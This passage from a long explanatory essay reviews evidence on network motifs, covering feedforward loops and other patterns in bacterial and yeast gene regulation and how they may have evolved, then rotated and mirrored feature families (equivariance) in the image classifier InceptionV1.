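The threefold speed-up therefore depends on repression at the promoter. The experiment gives weaker evidence about the arrow from CRP to GalS, which makes the circuit a feedforward loop. GalR, which CRP does not control, binds to the same site as GalS, so removing the site disrupted repression by both. A stricter test would keep GalS at a constant level. Mangan and colleagues argued that such a design would be slower, but they did not build it. The response they timed was also small. Without D-fucose, expression rose from 0.4 units on glucose to 0.5 on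 mannose, with a measurement error of about 0.1. With D-fucose, it reached 4.7.

Synthetic circuits avoid some of these complications, because the biologist chooses the wiring. Alon's group built one in which the repressor TetR, fused to a fluorescent protein, represses its own gene. It responded about five times as fast as a circuit without the feedback. Mangan and colleagues also describe an incoherent loop that Weiss and colleagues assembled from well-studied bacterial regulators. The loop produced the predicted pulse. Synthetic circuits show that the wiring can produce the behaviour. The galactose experiment also shows that the behaviour can persist amid a cell's other interactions. For example, the galactose enzymes destroy the molecule that detaches GalS.

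These tests cover only a few of the hundreds of gene systems in *E. coli* and yeast that contain feedforward loops. Whether the results extend to the rest depends on how much the wiring determines them.

### One wiring, many behaviours

Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, argued that a motif's structure has too little bearing on its function to determine it. They modelled the bi-fan, in which two regulators act on the same two targets, with about 30 differential equations. They simulated five versions, drawing on bi-fans in yeast, and gave them steady inputs, hour-long pulses and successive pulses.

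Under steady inputs, one version of the bi-fan passed each input through to an output. Another acted as an AND gate, and a third, with the same arrows and signs, acted as an OR gate. The responses to pulses also varied in height, steepness and timing. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour and that finding a bi-fan in a network reveals little without measurements of its dynamics.

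The AND and OR rules were built into the model. In the AND version, both regulators had to bind before the cell could make the protein, and in the OR version either was enough. But a wiring diagram doesn't show which rule a real promoter follows, and a census that ignores signs also leaves out whether each connection activates or represses its target. The result is a serious objection to inferring a motif's function from how often it occurs. It leaves open whether one could predict the behaviour from the wiring, the signs and the gate together.

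In *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, Payne and Wagner (2015) examined every possible three-gene circuit in a simple model. Each gene is on or off, and a table gives its next state for each of the circuit's eight possible states. The three tables have 24 binary entries in total, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible circuits. These circuits have 104 different wirings if self-regulation counts as an arrow and the arrows' signs (activation or repression) are ignored.

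Payne and Wagner defined a function as one or more pairs of states, each made up of a starting state and the steady state that the circuit reaches from it. By this definition, every wiring can perform at least 12 functions, and the median is 994. The feedforward loop can perform 64, the same number as three genes with no connections.

That last result is weaker evidence against the feedforward loop than it seems, because it follows from a definition that considers only where a circuit ends up. The loop contains no feedback, so X settles at a fixed value, Y settles according to X, and Z according to both. Each circuit therefore has a single end state wherever it starts. With a suitable choice of tables, any of the eight starting states can lead to any of the eight end states, which gives 8 × 8 = 64. The same holds for three unconnected genes. Payne and Wagner acknowledge that this definition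 cannot capture a delay or a faster response. They do show that one can seldom identify a circuit's steady states from its wiring without knowing how each gene combines its inputs.

Measurements in cells support the objection more strongly than either model does. In *Large-Scale Functional Analysis of CRP-Mediated Feed-Forward Loops*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2018) used a mutant of *E. coli* that cannot make its own cAMP, so they could control the cAMP dose. They measured the expression of target genes in 202 feedforward loops that begin with CRP, covering all eight combinations of signs. Loops with the same signs as the galactose loop were in groups where expression rose with the dose, in a group where it fell, and in one where it peaked at an intermediate dose. One of the rising groups consisted mostly of two types, this incoherent loop and the coherent loop with three positive arrows.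 Signs alone therefore did not predict how a gene responded to the dose. The experiment did not measure timing, and some of the loops may have further regulators that are missing from the databases.

A single loop can behave differently under different conditions. When Mangan and colleagues varied the amount of D-fucose in the galactose experiment, the overshoot gradually changed to a steady climb, although the cells' wiring stayed the same. *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes* (2008) reports that the target's activity in the galactose loop can also rise and then fall as the input signal gets stronger.

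A motif may also do several useful things at once. *Negative auto-regulation increases the input dynamic-range of the arabinose system* (Madar, Dekel and colleagues, 2011) lists three potential functions of negative autoregulation: a faster response, protection against noise, and an output more nearly proportional to the input. These functions are compatible, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others. It also does not show which of them, if any, explains why the motif is there.

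### Jobs that only some wirings can do

The objection concerns what a given wiring can do. In *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009) instead started from a task, adaptation, and searched for every wiring that could perform it. A system adapts if it responds to a change in its input and then returns to its earlier output, even though the input stays at the new level. Bacteria do this when they follow a chemical trail, which lets them detect further changes against a new background.

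Ma and colleagues considered networks of three enzymes, in which A receives the input, B regulates, and C gives the output. There are 16,038 such wirings in which the input can affect the output. They simulated each with 10,000 sets of parameters, about 160 million circuits in all. In most of the simulations they raised the input by 20 percent. A circuit counted as adapting if its output changed by more than 20 percent at first and then returned to within 2 percent of its original level. Only 395 wirings adapted with more than 10 of their parameter sets, and all 395 contained at least one of two core designs.

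In the first design, an incoherent feedforward loop, A activates C while B, which A also activates, inhibits it (or the two effects on C are reversed). The level of C changes according to an equation of the form

dC/dt = A f(C) − B g(C)

where f and g depend only on C. If the steady level of B is proportional to A, so that B = kA, then setting the equation to zero gives f(C) = k g(C). The input has dropped out, and C must return to the same level whatever the input is. C still responds at first because B takes time to catch up with A.

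The second design is a negative feedback loop that passes through B. Under the right conditions, B changes at a rate proportional to the gap between C and a fixed target:

dB/dt = k(C − C*)

B stops changing only when C equals C*, so any lasting difference between the two keeps pushing C back toward C*. Engineers use the same principle, integral control, in machines that must hold a steady output.

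Both designs need suitable parameters as well as the right connections. In the feedforward design, B is proportional to A only if the reaction that activates B is saturated, so that its rate no longer depends on how much inactive B is left, and the reverse reaction is far from saturation. Of the 2,916 wirings that contain an incoherent feedforward loop, only 229 adapted robustly. The search is therefore much better evidence of which wirings cannot adapt than of what a given incoherent loop will do.

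Other work suggests that the finding does not depend on the details of enzymes. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* (2017) reports the same two classes in models of gene networks, though there the feedback design works only if B also activates its own gene. *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* (2016) gives a broader theorem. If an input only rises or only falls, but the output reverses direction, the network must contain an incoherent feedforward loop or a negative feedback loop. A researcher who measures such a reversal can therefore infer that the network contains at least one of these loops without knowing its parameters.

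Payne and Wagner's results similarly suggest that fewer wirings will work when a circuit has to do more. On average, 89 percent of wirings could produce a single pairing of a starting state with an end state, but only 42 percent could produce a combination of two pairings.

Macía, Widder and Solé (2009), in *Specialized or flexible feed-forward loop motifs*, proposed treating the relation between wiring and function as probabilistic. They estimated how likely a loop with arbitrary parameters is to show each of six responses, including gradual changes and pulses in either direction. They compared the incoherent galactose type of loop with a coherent type that differs only in that X represses Y instead of activating it. The coherent loop usually produced a gradual rise. The incoherent loop had four possible responses with similar probabilities, and the pulse that textbooks associate with it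 is only one of them.

These probabilities describe parameters chosen without regard to function, but a cell's parameters evolved. A response that is rare in the model could be common in nature if selection favoured it.

Macía and colleagues also found occasional pulses from the coherent loop, which seems to contradict the theorem. This is probably because their model allows X and Y together to affect Z in a way that neither does alone. X can activate Z when Y is absent and repress it when Y is present. The arrow from X to Z then has no fixed sign, so labels such as "coherent" don't apply.

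### What the wiring supports

A motif's response is predictable when the signs of its connections and its gate are known and its parameters are in a suitable range. Biologists have confirmed several such predictions in cells. The wiring alone excludes some behaviours and makes others more or less likely, but it does not give the motif a single function that can be read from its arrows.

*Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (2021) reduces the information needed to describe a feedforward loop to the difference in delay between its two routes and the logic that combines them at Z. A longer chain in place of Y could therefore have the same effect, although such circuits are rare in known gene networks. This also means that the loop creates no delay where nothing takes time to build up, so a feedforward loop in a language model does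 not perform the arabinose loop's function just because it has the same shape.

The range of parameters matters because cells cannot reach every value a modeller can choose. In *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026) model the small molecules that bind to transcription factors and make them more or less active, as D-fucose does to GalS. With the parameter values in one of their examples, such a molecule can change a factor's effective binding strength to DNA about a thousandfold. The cell cannot use that molecule to switch on a behaviour that appears in the equations only outside that range.

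A biologist who finds a coherent loop of three activators in an unfamiliar organism can test how it works by deleting Y. If Z's promoter has an AND gate, the cell should stop making Z. If it has an OR gate, Z should still switch on promptly but shut off without the usual delay, as the flagella genes did in cells without FliA.

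## Why the same patterns recur in evolved networks

Experiments on living cells can show what a feedforward loop does, but not why genomes contain so many. According to *The impact of whole genome duplications on the human gene regulatory networks* (2021), "the common lore" is that natural selection favoured some motifs because they perform useful computations. Biologists have also proposed that motifs are by-products of how genomes grow and mutate, or that they follow from the large-scale structure of the network. All three causes can act at once, so counting motifs is not enough to tell them apart.

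### Selection for what a motif does

If selection favours a pattern, unrelated genes should repeatedly come to form it. Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, tested whether this had happened or whether cells had copied a few ancestral circuits. They counted two circuits of the same type as related if every gene in one had a sequence similar to that of its counterpart in the other. In *E. coli*, they found no related circuits among 11 feedforward loops or among 27 bi-fans. In yeast, 43 of the 48 feedforward loops were unrelated to any other, and the remaining five formed a single family. A family of five is slightly larger than expected by chance (P = 0.05), but it disappeared when they used only the most reliable regulatory data.

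They concluded that the repeated evolution of these circuits "makes a strong case for their optimal design". The evidence does not go that far. It rules out the copying of whole circuits, but a pattern will also arise repeatedly if mutations produce it easily, and new regulatory connections are easy to produce. A transcription factor recognizes a short stretch of DNA and tolerates a few mismatches. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019), in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, calculated how many weak binding sites a given factor should have by chance in a regulatory region 150 DNA letters long:

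0.0038 × 137 × 2 ≈ 1

Here 0.0038 is the probability that a random eight-letter sequence has exactly two mismatches, 137 is the number of possible positions, and the transcription factor can bind in two orientations. Weak connections therefore appear constantly, and selection can strengthen them, remove them or leave them unchanged.

Researchers can impose a function on a computer model and see which motifs follow. In *Motifs emerge from function in model gene regulatory networks* (2011), Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues gave model networks of 16 genes one of two tasks. Some networks had to hold any of two to four stable patterns of gene activity, much as one genome supports several cell types. Others had to step through a repeating cycle of eight patterns, roughly as a dividing cell does. None of the millions of random networks they generated did either task well, so they used an algorithm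 that samples better-performing networks more often. They then kept only the connections whose loss would make a network perform much worse, and counted the motifs among them.

The networks with stable patterns were rich in one motif, a switch made of two genes that repress each other and activate themselves. Networks with two stable patterns had 0.7 switches on average, those with three had 2.4, and those with four had 3.0, compared with about 0.002 in degree-preserving randomizations. The cycling networks had no switches. They had an average of 2.3 bi-fans, along with other four-gene motifs, and the stable networks had none of these. The model was the same in both cases, so the task must account for the difference. Burda and colleagues showed that function can make motifs common, but they did not explain the best-known motif, the feedforward loop, which was not prominent for either task.

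Xiong and colleagues tested the feedforward loop by simulating the evolution of networks with parameters taken mostly from yeast. Mutations altered binding sites, changed protein properties, and duplicated or deleted genes. Networks gained fitness if they switched on an output gene in response to a sustained signal and ignored a 10-minute one. Coherent loops with an AND gate evolved often in the runs that reached high fitness. When the team added a binding site that let one regulator switch on the output by itself, the networks responded to short signals and their fitness fell.

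Three sets of control runs used the same mutations but had no selection, no short signals, or no penalty for responding to short signals. AND-gated loops evolved much less often in all three. These controls are a better null model than swapping edges because they include the biases of mutation. They show that selection for filtering out short signals is enough to make the loop common in a model, but not that this happened in yeast or bacteria. Selection for other tasks may not have the same effect. For example, Knabe and colleagues had earlier selected networks for turning periodic pulses into a smooth wave, and no common motif evolved. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it helps to examine the fittest runs separately, as they and Burda's team did.

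When Xiong and colleagues prevented the signal from acting directly on the output gene, selection for filtering also produced a second wiring, the AND-gated bi-parallel motif. In this motif, the signal activates two factors, and the output needs both. The two routes have the same number of steps, but one factor responds more slowly, which provides the delay that comes from the extra step in a feedforward loop. Of the 30 fittest networks among 238, 18 evolved an AND-gated feedforward loop and 26 evolved an AND-gated bi-parallel motif, so at least 14 evolved both.

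The bi-parallel motif evolved even more often in control runs without short external signals, whereas the AND-gated feedforward loop did not evolve there. This is probably because random fluctuations in gene activity create brief false signals inside the cell. A bi-parallel motif switches on its output by accident only if two separate false signals occur, while one may be enough in a feedforward loop because the first factor can activate the second.

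Yet the bi-parallel motif is not overrepresented in the gene networks of bacteria or yeast. Xiong and colleagues point out that a signal from outside the cell is not a transcription factor, so a map of gene regulation leaves out the top node of the motif. Counting motifs in such a map can therefore miss a pattern that selection favours.

### By-products of how genomes grow

Genomes grow largely by copying genes. A new copy starts out with the same binding sites as the original and, if it codes for a transcription factor, the same targets. Suppose a transcription factor X activates itself and a gene Z. After X is duplicated, X and its copy X′ both activate Z, and each activates the other. If a mutation stops X′ from activating X, the result is a feedforward loop: X acts on Z both directly and through X′. Conant and Wagner's comparison of circuits would miss this origin, because it matched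 the genes of one loop with those of another and did not check whether genes within the same loop were related.

Common ancestry may explain some feedforward loops in yeast. In *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs*, Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola (2005) describe eight such loops in the system that protects yeast from drugs, all beginning with the related regulators *PDR1* and *PDR3*. The two regulators respond to different signals, the connection between them is weak, and there is no evidence that they cooperate at their shared targets. The loops therefore lack the conditions needed to produce a delay, and Mazurie and colleagues attribute the motif to the regulators' common origin.

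Duplication may have shaped much of the rest of the network too. Holding reports in *Copies key for gene networks* that Teichmann and Babu (2004) compared related genes in *E. coli* and yeast and estimated that duplication followed by divergence could account for up to 90 percent of regulatory interactions. This fits with Conant and Wagner's result because a gene can inherit a single connection without the cell copying a whole circuit.

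In *Evolving complexity* (2019), Solé and Valverde develop their 2006 argument that motifs may be "spandrels". In architecture, a spandrel is the space left between two arches. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word in 1979 for a biological feature that arises as a side effect of something else.

Solé and Valverde's evidence is a model of how protein networks grow. At each step the model copies a random protein with all its links, deletes each copied link with probability δ, and adds α new links on average. If the average protein has K links, the new one arrives with (1 − δ)K + α. Because every link has two ends, the average stays constant when a new protein brings K/2 links:

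(1 − δ)K + α = K/2, so K = 2α/(2δ − 1)

With δ = 0.6 and α = 0.2, for example, the average settles at two links. If δ is one half or less, the network keeps getting denser. Solé and Valverde tuned the deletion rate to give sparse networks like those in cells, but the model does not select patterns for their function. It still reproduced how often patterns of three and four proteins occur in human and yeast networks.

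Links in these networks represent physical contact and have no direction, so the model cannot distinguish a feedforward loop from a feedback loop. In "Feed Forward Loop Circuits as a Side Effect of Genome Evolution" (2006), Cordero and Hogeweg modeled gene regulation with gene duplication and the gain and loss of binding sites. Xiong and colleagues accept that duplication can enrich a network for feedforward loops in general, but say that nobody had shown this for the coherent type with three activators. Several biologists, including Michael Lynch, who argued in 2007 that non-adaptive processes shape genetic networks, wanted adaptive explanations tested against a model of evolution without selection for the motif.

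### Do species keep their motifs?

If a motif is important to a cell, related species should tend to keep or lose its genes together. Mazurie and colleagues tested this by comparing baker's yeast with four other yeasts, which together span about as wide an evolutionary range as vertebrates and their closest relatives. For each group of three connected genes, they counted the species that had some but not all of the three. This count runs from 0, when the genes are always kept or lost together, to 4, when all four species have only some of them.

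The scores of 481 motif instances did not differ significantly from those of all 9,962 three-gene patterns in the network (P = 0.348). Genes chosen at random had clearly different scores, so the test could detect that connected genes tend to stay together, but it detected no additional effect of being in a motif. However, the test measures only whether the genes are present. Two species could have the same three genes connected differently, or unrelated genes that form the same motif.

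Mazurie and colleagues also examined five well-studied yeast systems and found that motifs were not central to any of them. Most of the signal processing depended on other mechanisms, such as moving proteins around the cell or breaking them down. One of the five is less clear-cut than they suggest. When good sources of nitrogen run out, the activator Gln3 switches on genes for using poorer sources. It also switches on *DAL80*, whose protein represses the same genes after a delay. This wiring forms an incoherent feedforward loop, and the genes are active for only a limited time, as expected from such a loop. Mazurie and colleagues counted only two-gene motifs in this system and attributed the timing to negative feedback from *DAL80*.

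### Constraints from the whole network

A network's overall structure can also make some patterns hard to avoid. Cosentino Lagomarsino, Jona and colleagues (2007), in *Hierarchy and feedback in the evolution of the Escherichia coli transcription network*, describe the *E. coli* network as essentially feedforward, apart from the many transcription factors that regulate themselves. In such a network, as with one-way signals in the worm, feedback loops cannot form between different factors, so every triangle must be a feedforward loop.

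Hierarchy explains why the triangles are feedforward loops rather than feedback loops, but not why the *E. coli* network has almost six times as many feedforward loops as its randomized copies. Few of those copies contain any feedback loops, so turning every feedback loop into a feedforward loop by reversing one arrow would barely raise the average number of feedforward loops per copy.

Shared targets explain more of the excess. In yeast, the cluster of 17 feedforward loops that Gorochowski and colleagues described depends on a single arrow, from *GLN3* to *DAL80*. If the shared targets came first, one mutation could have completed all 17 loops at once, and they would not be evidence that selection favoured the pattern 17 separate times. The eight loops in the drug-resistance system similarly depend on the arrow from *PDR1* to *PDR3*.

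In *E. coli*, CRP controls many intermediate regulators, each of which handles a different metabolic process. If CRP also acts directly on the genes those regulators control, the cell will have many feedforward loops. Selection may have favoured this arrangement because it coordinates the use of different foods, whether or not the delay in each loop is useful.

Gorochowski and colleagues found an excess of feedforward loops even in e-mail and air-traffic networks, and they suggest that the loop may be a generic building block with an important function in all the networks they studied. But people who write to the same person are also likely to write to each other, which would create triangles even if the triangles had no function. Triangles arose without a function in Artzy-Randrup's toy network too, because nearby nodes were more likely to be connected.

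### When two motifs work equally well

Selection for a function can explain why cells have a circuit that performs it, but may not explain why they have one motif instead of another. In *Differences in evolutionary accessibility determine which equally effective regulatory motif evolves*, Xiong, Gerstein and Masel (2020) separated these two questions by selecting simulated networks for producing a pulse. A pulse needs an output gen​e that switches on quickly and a repressor that later turns it down. The signal activates the repressor in an incoherent feedforward loop, while the output activates it in a negative feedback loop.

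Both incoherent loops and feedback loops evolved, with feedback loops becoming more common when selection favoured a tall pulse. When the team prevented one motif from evolving, the fittest networks did just as well with the other, but the motifs differed in how easily they could evolve. A feedback loop needs the output gene to activate a repressor, which it does poorly at first because it makes little protein. In the first 10,000 steps of selection for a low pulse, 4.9 percent of the mutations tried in networks without an incoherent loop created one, compared with 2.6 percent for feedback loops. The mutations that created incoherent loops were also about twice as likely to be accepted. When selection favoured a tall pulse, the output gene evolved higher activity, and mutations that created feedback loops became the more common kind.

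Earlier steps also affected which motif came next. Most feedback loops evolved from a hybrid circuit that contained both motifs and then lost the connection from the signal to the repressor. This route preserved the partial solution the network already had.

Evidence from real yeast networks was mixed. Across 46 feedback loops and 30 incoherent loops, output genes were more active in the feedback loops, as the simulations predicted. But the input genes of feedback loops also responded more strongly, which the model did not predict. The 46 feedback loops share only eight output genes, and 18 of them have the same one, *GAT1*, so the effective sample is smaller than 46. The feedback loops might also cause the high activity rather than result from it. And because the two motifs performed equally well in the simulations, Xiong, Gerstein and Masel could not tell whether ease of evolution would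 still determine which motif evolved if one performed better.

Ease of evolution may also help explain why some types of feedforward loop are more common than others. Widder, Solé and Macía (2012), in *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks*, calculated how likely each type is to perform each of several functions. The sharpness of the peak in a type's probabilities correlates well with how common that type is in nature. The correlation covers only eight types, but it suggests that a motif's abundance may depend on the range of functions it can take on as well as on how well it performs any one of them.

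The fact that a pattern is more common than chance would predict therefore does not by itself show that selection favoured it for its function. Stronger evidence would be that the pattern becomes rarer when selection for that function stops but the processes that build the network stay the same. Researchers can test this in a simulation, but they cannot rerun the evolution of yeast. In an artificial neural network, they would have to separate the pattern's usefulness from the effects of architecture and training.

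## Rotated and mirrored copies of one feature

Equivariance, the presence of several transformed copies of one feature, is the best-documented circuit motif. Because InceptionV1 is convolutional, it automatically has a copy of each feature at every position in the image. Training also produced rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies, which the designers did not build in. Each of these copies has to form from its own random starting weights, because training has no step like gene duplication that copies one neuron's weights to another.

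### The definition applied to ten neurons

A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in some set, such as all rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees. On the left, g acts on the input. On the right, it acts on the output, where it can be a different operation. In a convolutional layer both are shifts: moving the image to the right moves the layer's map of activations to the right, apart from effects at the borders and in layers that shrink the map. If the operation on the right does nothing, so that f(g·x) = f(x), the function is invariant. Invariance is therefore a special case of equivariance.

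For the ten curve detectors in one early layer of InceptionV1, f takes the part of the image around one position and returns a list of ten activations. Rotating the image about that position should reorder the list. If the detectors preferred evenly spaced angles, neighbouring ones would be 36 degrees apart, and rotating the image by 36 degrees would pass each activation to the next detector. A rotation of 10 degrees would fall between the angles of two detectors, so no reordering could match it exactly. Olah and colleagues say in their December 2020 article on equivariance that the detectors satisfy the definition at least approximately.

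The motif is narrower than the definition in one way and looser in another. A function can be equivariant without containing transformed copies of anything. On the other hand, Olah and colleagues count some families as examples even though a copy is missing, or though no simple operation on the image turns one member into another. InceptionV1 has separate detectors for dogs with short snouts and dogs with long snouts, for instance. The main families are easier to define:

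| Transformation | Examples in InceptionV1 | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Detectors of curves, lines and edges | Mostly early layers |
| Scale | Circle detectors of many sizes | Small circles in early layers, large ones later |
| Hue | Detectors of one colour surrounded by its opposite | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Reflection | Detectors of dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | Mostly middle layers |

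A feature's symmetry affects how many copies the network needs. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees, and detectors of hatched textures only 90. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and angle. Replacing each hue with its opposite has the same effect as turning the image by 180 degrees, so four hues and four angles, in steps of 90 degrees, give eight different detectors instead of sixteen.

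Photographs contain edges and curves at every angle, but the dogs in them usually face left or right and are seldom upside down. This probably explains the shift from rotated copies to mirrored pairs.

### How the weights produce the copies

Olah and colleagues sort equivariant circuits by whether the features at each end are invariant or equivariant. An invariant-to-equivariant circuit builds a family of rotated features from parts that have no direction. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) traced one in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. They found 15 neurons in an early layer that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Each neuron prefers one direction, and together they cover all 360 degrees.

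Such neurons could inherit their direction from earlier neurons that already have one, or they could arrange directionless inputs differently in space. To find out, Schubert and colleagues used matrix factorization, which summarizes a large table of weights as a few patterns. The incoming weights separated into two groups of neurons, one for fine detail and one for smooth texture. Both groups' responses to artificial textures depended on how fine the texture was and mostly ignored its angle. Every detector uses the same two groups. Fine detail excites it on one side and inhibits it on the other, smooth texture does the reverse, and this arrangement rotates from one detector to the next. At least one contributing neuron did not fit this pattern neatly because it already had spatial structure.

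Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, each time 29 to 33 percent of the way through the network. They also found the two groups in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a network related to InceptionV4. The circuit therefore also occurs outside InceptionV1, although all these networks are convolutional and were trained on photographs.

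An equivariant-to-invariant circuit does the opposite, combining rotated or mirrored copies of a feature into one neuron that responds to all of them. InceptionV1 has detectors of green beside purple at several angles. A later neuron combines them to detect a green centre surrounded by purple, giving each detector a positive weight on the part of the rim where its angle matches the boundary. Rotating the image moves activity from one contrast detector to another but leaves the later neuron's total input about the same. The weights have the same pattern as in the high-low frequency circuit, with inputs and outputs exchanged. The circuit that merges left-facing and right-facing dog heads does the same for reflection, and is also an example of unioning over cases.

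In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, the features at both ends rotate. The connections from early curve detectors to later ones are an example. Take four detectors in each layer, for curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. There are 4 × 4 = 16 connections between the layers. If the network is symmetric, a connection's weight depends only on the angle between the two curves. In symbols,

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b))

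where T turns both features by the same amount. The 16 weights then take only four values:

| | To 0° | To 90° | To 180° | To 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0° | p | q | r | s |
| From 90° | s | p | q | r |
| From 180° | r | s | p | q |
| From 270° | q | r | s | p |

Olah and colleagues found that the early detector with the same orientation excites a later detector and the one with the opposite orientation inhibits it, so p is positive and r is negative. Suppose p = 1, r = −1 and q = s = 0. If only the early 0° detector is active, with a value of 1, the later detectors receive (1, 0, −1, 0). The network replaces negative values with zero, which leaves (1, 0, 0, 0). Turning the image by 90 degrees changes both the early and the later activations to (0, 1, 0, 0), because the symmetric weights make the later detectors rotated copies of one another, like the early ones.

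The negative weight also makes the later detectors more selective. Suppose a curve at 0° also weakly activates the early 180° detector, giving (1, 0, 0.3, 0). The later 0° detector receives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while the later 180° detector receives 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and does not activate. Consistent with this, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that in InceptionV1, curve detectors in two earlier layers respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, whereas the ten in the later layer do not.

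The reduction is greater for larger families. With ten evenly spaced detectors in each layer, 100 connections would reduce to ten distinct ones. In the real network, each connection is a grid of weights, and the pattern on the grid has to rotate too. A researcher who understands the connections into one curve detector can then predict those into the others, including which early detectors will inhibit them.

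### Testing the curve detectors

These circuits make sense only if the neurons detect curves. Cammarata and colleagues first checked this for one of the ten neurons. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to them. Strong responses reliably came from curves at the angle the neuron was thought to detect. The neuron is active at only about 11 percent of positions, and most of that activity is weak. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's average output. Many of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

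The team tested for equivariance by rotating images and recording the responses of the whole family. Each detector responded most strongly at its preferred angle and less on either side, and as one stopped responding, another started. They also drew curves from scratch, which let them vary the angle and radius separately. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii and were largely unaffected by colour and brightness.

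The team then rebuilt the curve detectors without training. Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in the curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared these artificial neurons with InceptionV1's and found that both responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of radii and angles. The rules they had read from InceptionV1's weights are therefore enough to detect curves. Similar responses alone would not prove that InceptionV1 uses those rules, since other weights could produce them too, but the team found the rules by inspecting InceptionV1's own weights.

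A further test used networks in which an engineer imposes the symmetry, much as convolution builds in a repetition that training tends to produce. The first layer of a fully connected network, in which every neuron has a weight from every pixel, learns the same edge-like filters at many positions. Convolution makes this unnecessary by applying each filter at every position. Group convolutions, a later design, extend this to rotations and other transformations by forcing the weight between two features, W(a→b), to equal the weight between their transformed copies, W(T(a)→T(b)).

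Olah and colleagues trained a network of this kind, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, on ImageNet photographs. They forced half of its neurons to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. The network contained analogues of several natural families, including detectors of curves, object boundaries, small bulges called divots, and fur that parts in a particular direction. The rotated copies are not evidence, because the architecture guaranteed them, but the team had correctly predicted which features would appear. However, they matched the features by eye, and the network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it. The result therefore does not show whether a good classifier with forced symmetry would learn the same families.

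### Gaps and imperfect copies

The real families are less tidy than the four-by-four table. Olah and colleagues say they chose the curve detectors in this example for their clean weights and even spacing, and also picked hue detectors with a simple circuit. Some families have missing members. One neuron may connect slightly differently from the others, or have an exception that a researcher who assumed perfect symmetry would overlook.

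Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the angles that the ten curve detectors cover. They suggested that "double curve" neurons, which each respond to two very different angles, partly fill these gaps. They also found that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift a detector's activation by several standard deviations, so the transition from one detector to the next is not smooth at a finer scale.

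Some of the gaps disappear if researchers treat directions in a layer's activations, instead of neurons, as the nodes. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports extra curve detectors, found with sparse autoencoders, that respond at angles where no neuron does. The autoencoders also split one double curve neuron mainly into two single curve features and a remaining double one. When the autoencoder was limited to fewer active features at a time, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger, which suggests that the double feature was an artefact of the method. The paper presents these as early examples rather than a systematic survey, but they show that a family can look incomplete because researchers chose the wrong nodes.

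### Finding families automatically

Researchers found the families of 2020 by looking through neurons one by one, which took a lot of work. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search in one layer of InceptionV1. The method makes 32 versions of a photograph, consisting of 16 rotations and the mirror image of each. An auxiliary network receives the layer's activations at one point of the original photograph and has to predict the activations at the corresponding point in all 32 versions, using only a few active features, as in a sparse autoencoder.

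Each feature has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version of the image. Comparing the blocks reveals the feature's symmetry. A curve detector's blocks match only after a full turn, while a line detector's also match after a half turn, as expected.

To find families, Gorton compared every pair of features i and j using

S(i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g·fⱼ)

where fᵢ is the list of all 32 blocks for feature i, g rearranges the blocks as a rotation or reflection would, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Two features that are rotated copies of each other score close to 1. When Gorton drew a map with similar features close together, it showed clusters that largely corresponded to the families already proposed for this layer. A map of ordinary sparse autoencoder features separated the families less clearly.

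The score is designed to ignore rotation, so rotated copies would end up together on any such map. It is more informative that different families stayed apart without anyone sorting them by hand. Gorton still had to choose the set of transformations in advance, so this search would not find the distinction between long and short snouts.

### Measuring equivariance in many networks

Feature-by-feature studies cannot easily show how common equivariance is, or what increases it. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, devised a score for each channel, which is the map of one neuron's activations across the image. For a channel c and a transformation g, it is

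E(c, g) = max over c′ of S(f(g·x)_c, g·f(x)_c′)

The equivariance score S compares channel c's map of a rotated image with the other maps the layer produces for the original image, after those maps are rotated too. S is the correlation between channel c's map and the best match, which comes from channel c′. The invariance score compares channel c only with itself. A high equivariance score with a low invariance score suggests that the layer has separate rotated copies of a feature.

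Bruintjes and colleagues used this to test whether a network learns rotated copies because its task involves rotation. They trained three sets of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits. The first saw upright digits. The second saw digits turned by multiples of 90 degrees and had to name the digit regardless of orientation. The third had to report both the digit and its orientation. In the early and middle layers, all three had much more rotation equivariance than invariance, and their scores differed little until late in the network. Rotated copies can therefore form without a task that involves rotation. Upright digits already contain strokes at many angles, which may be enough to produce them.

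Part of the difference between the two scores may come from the formula, because the best match among many channels will tend to score higher than a single channel, even if no channel is a true copy. The formula also takes the best match for each rotation separately, so it does not check that the matches form a consistent family, in which four quarter-turns lead back to the starting neuron. The method covers only multiples of 90 degrees because rotated images must fit the same grid of pixels.

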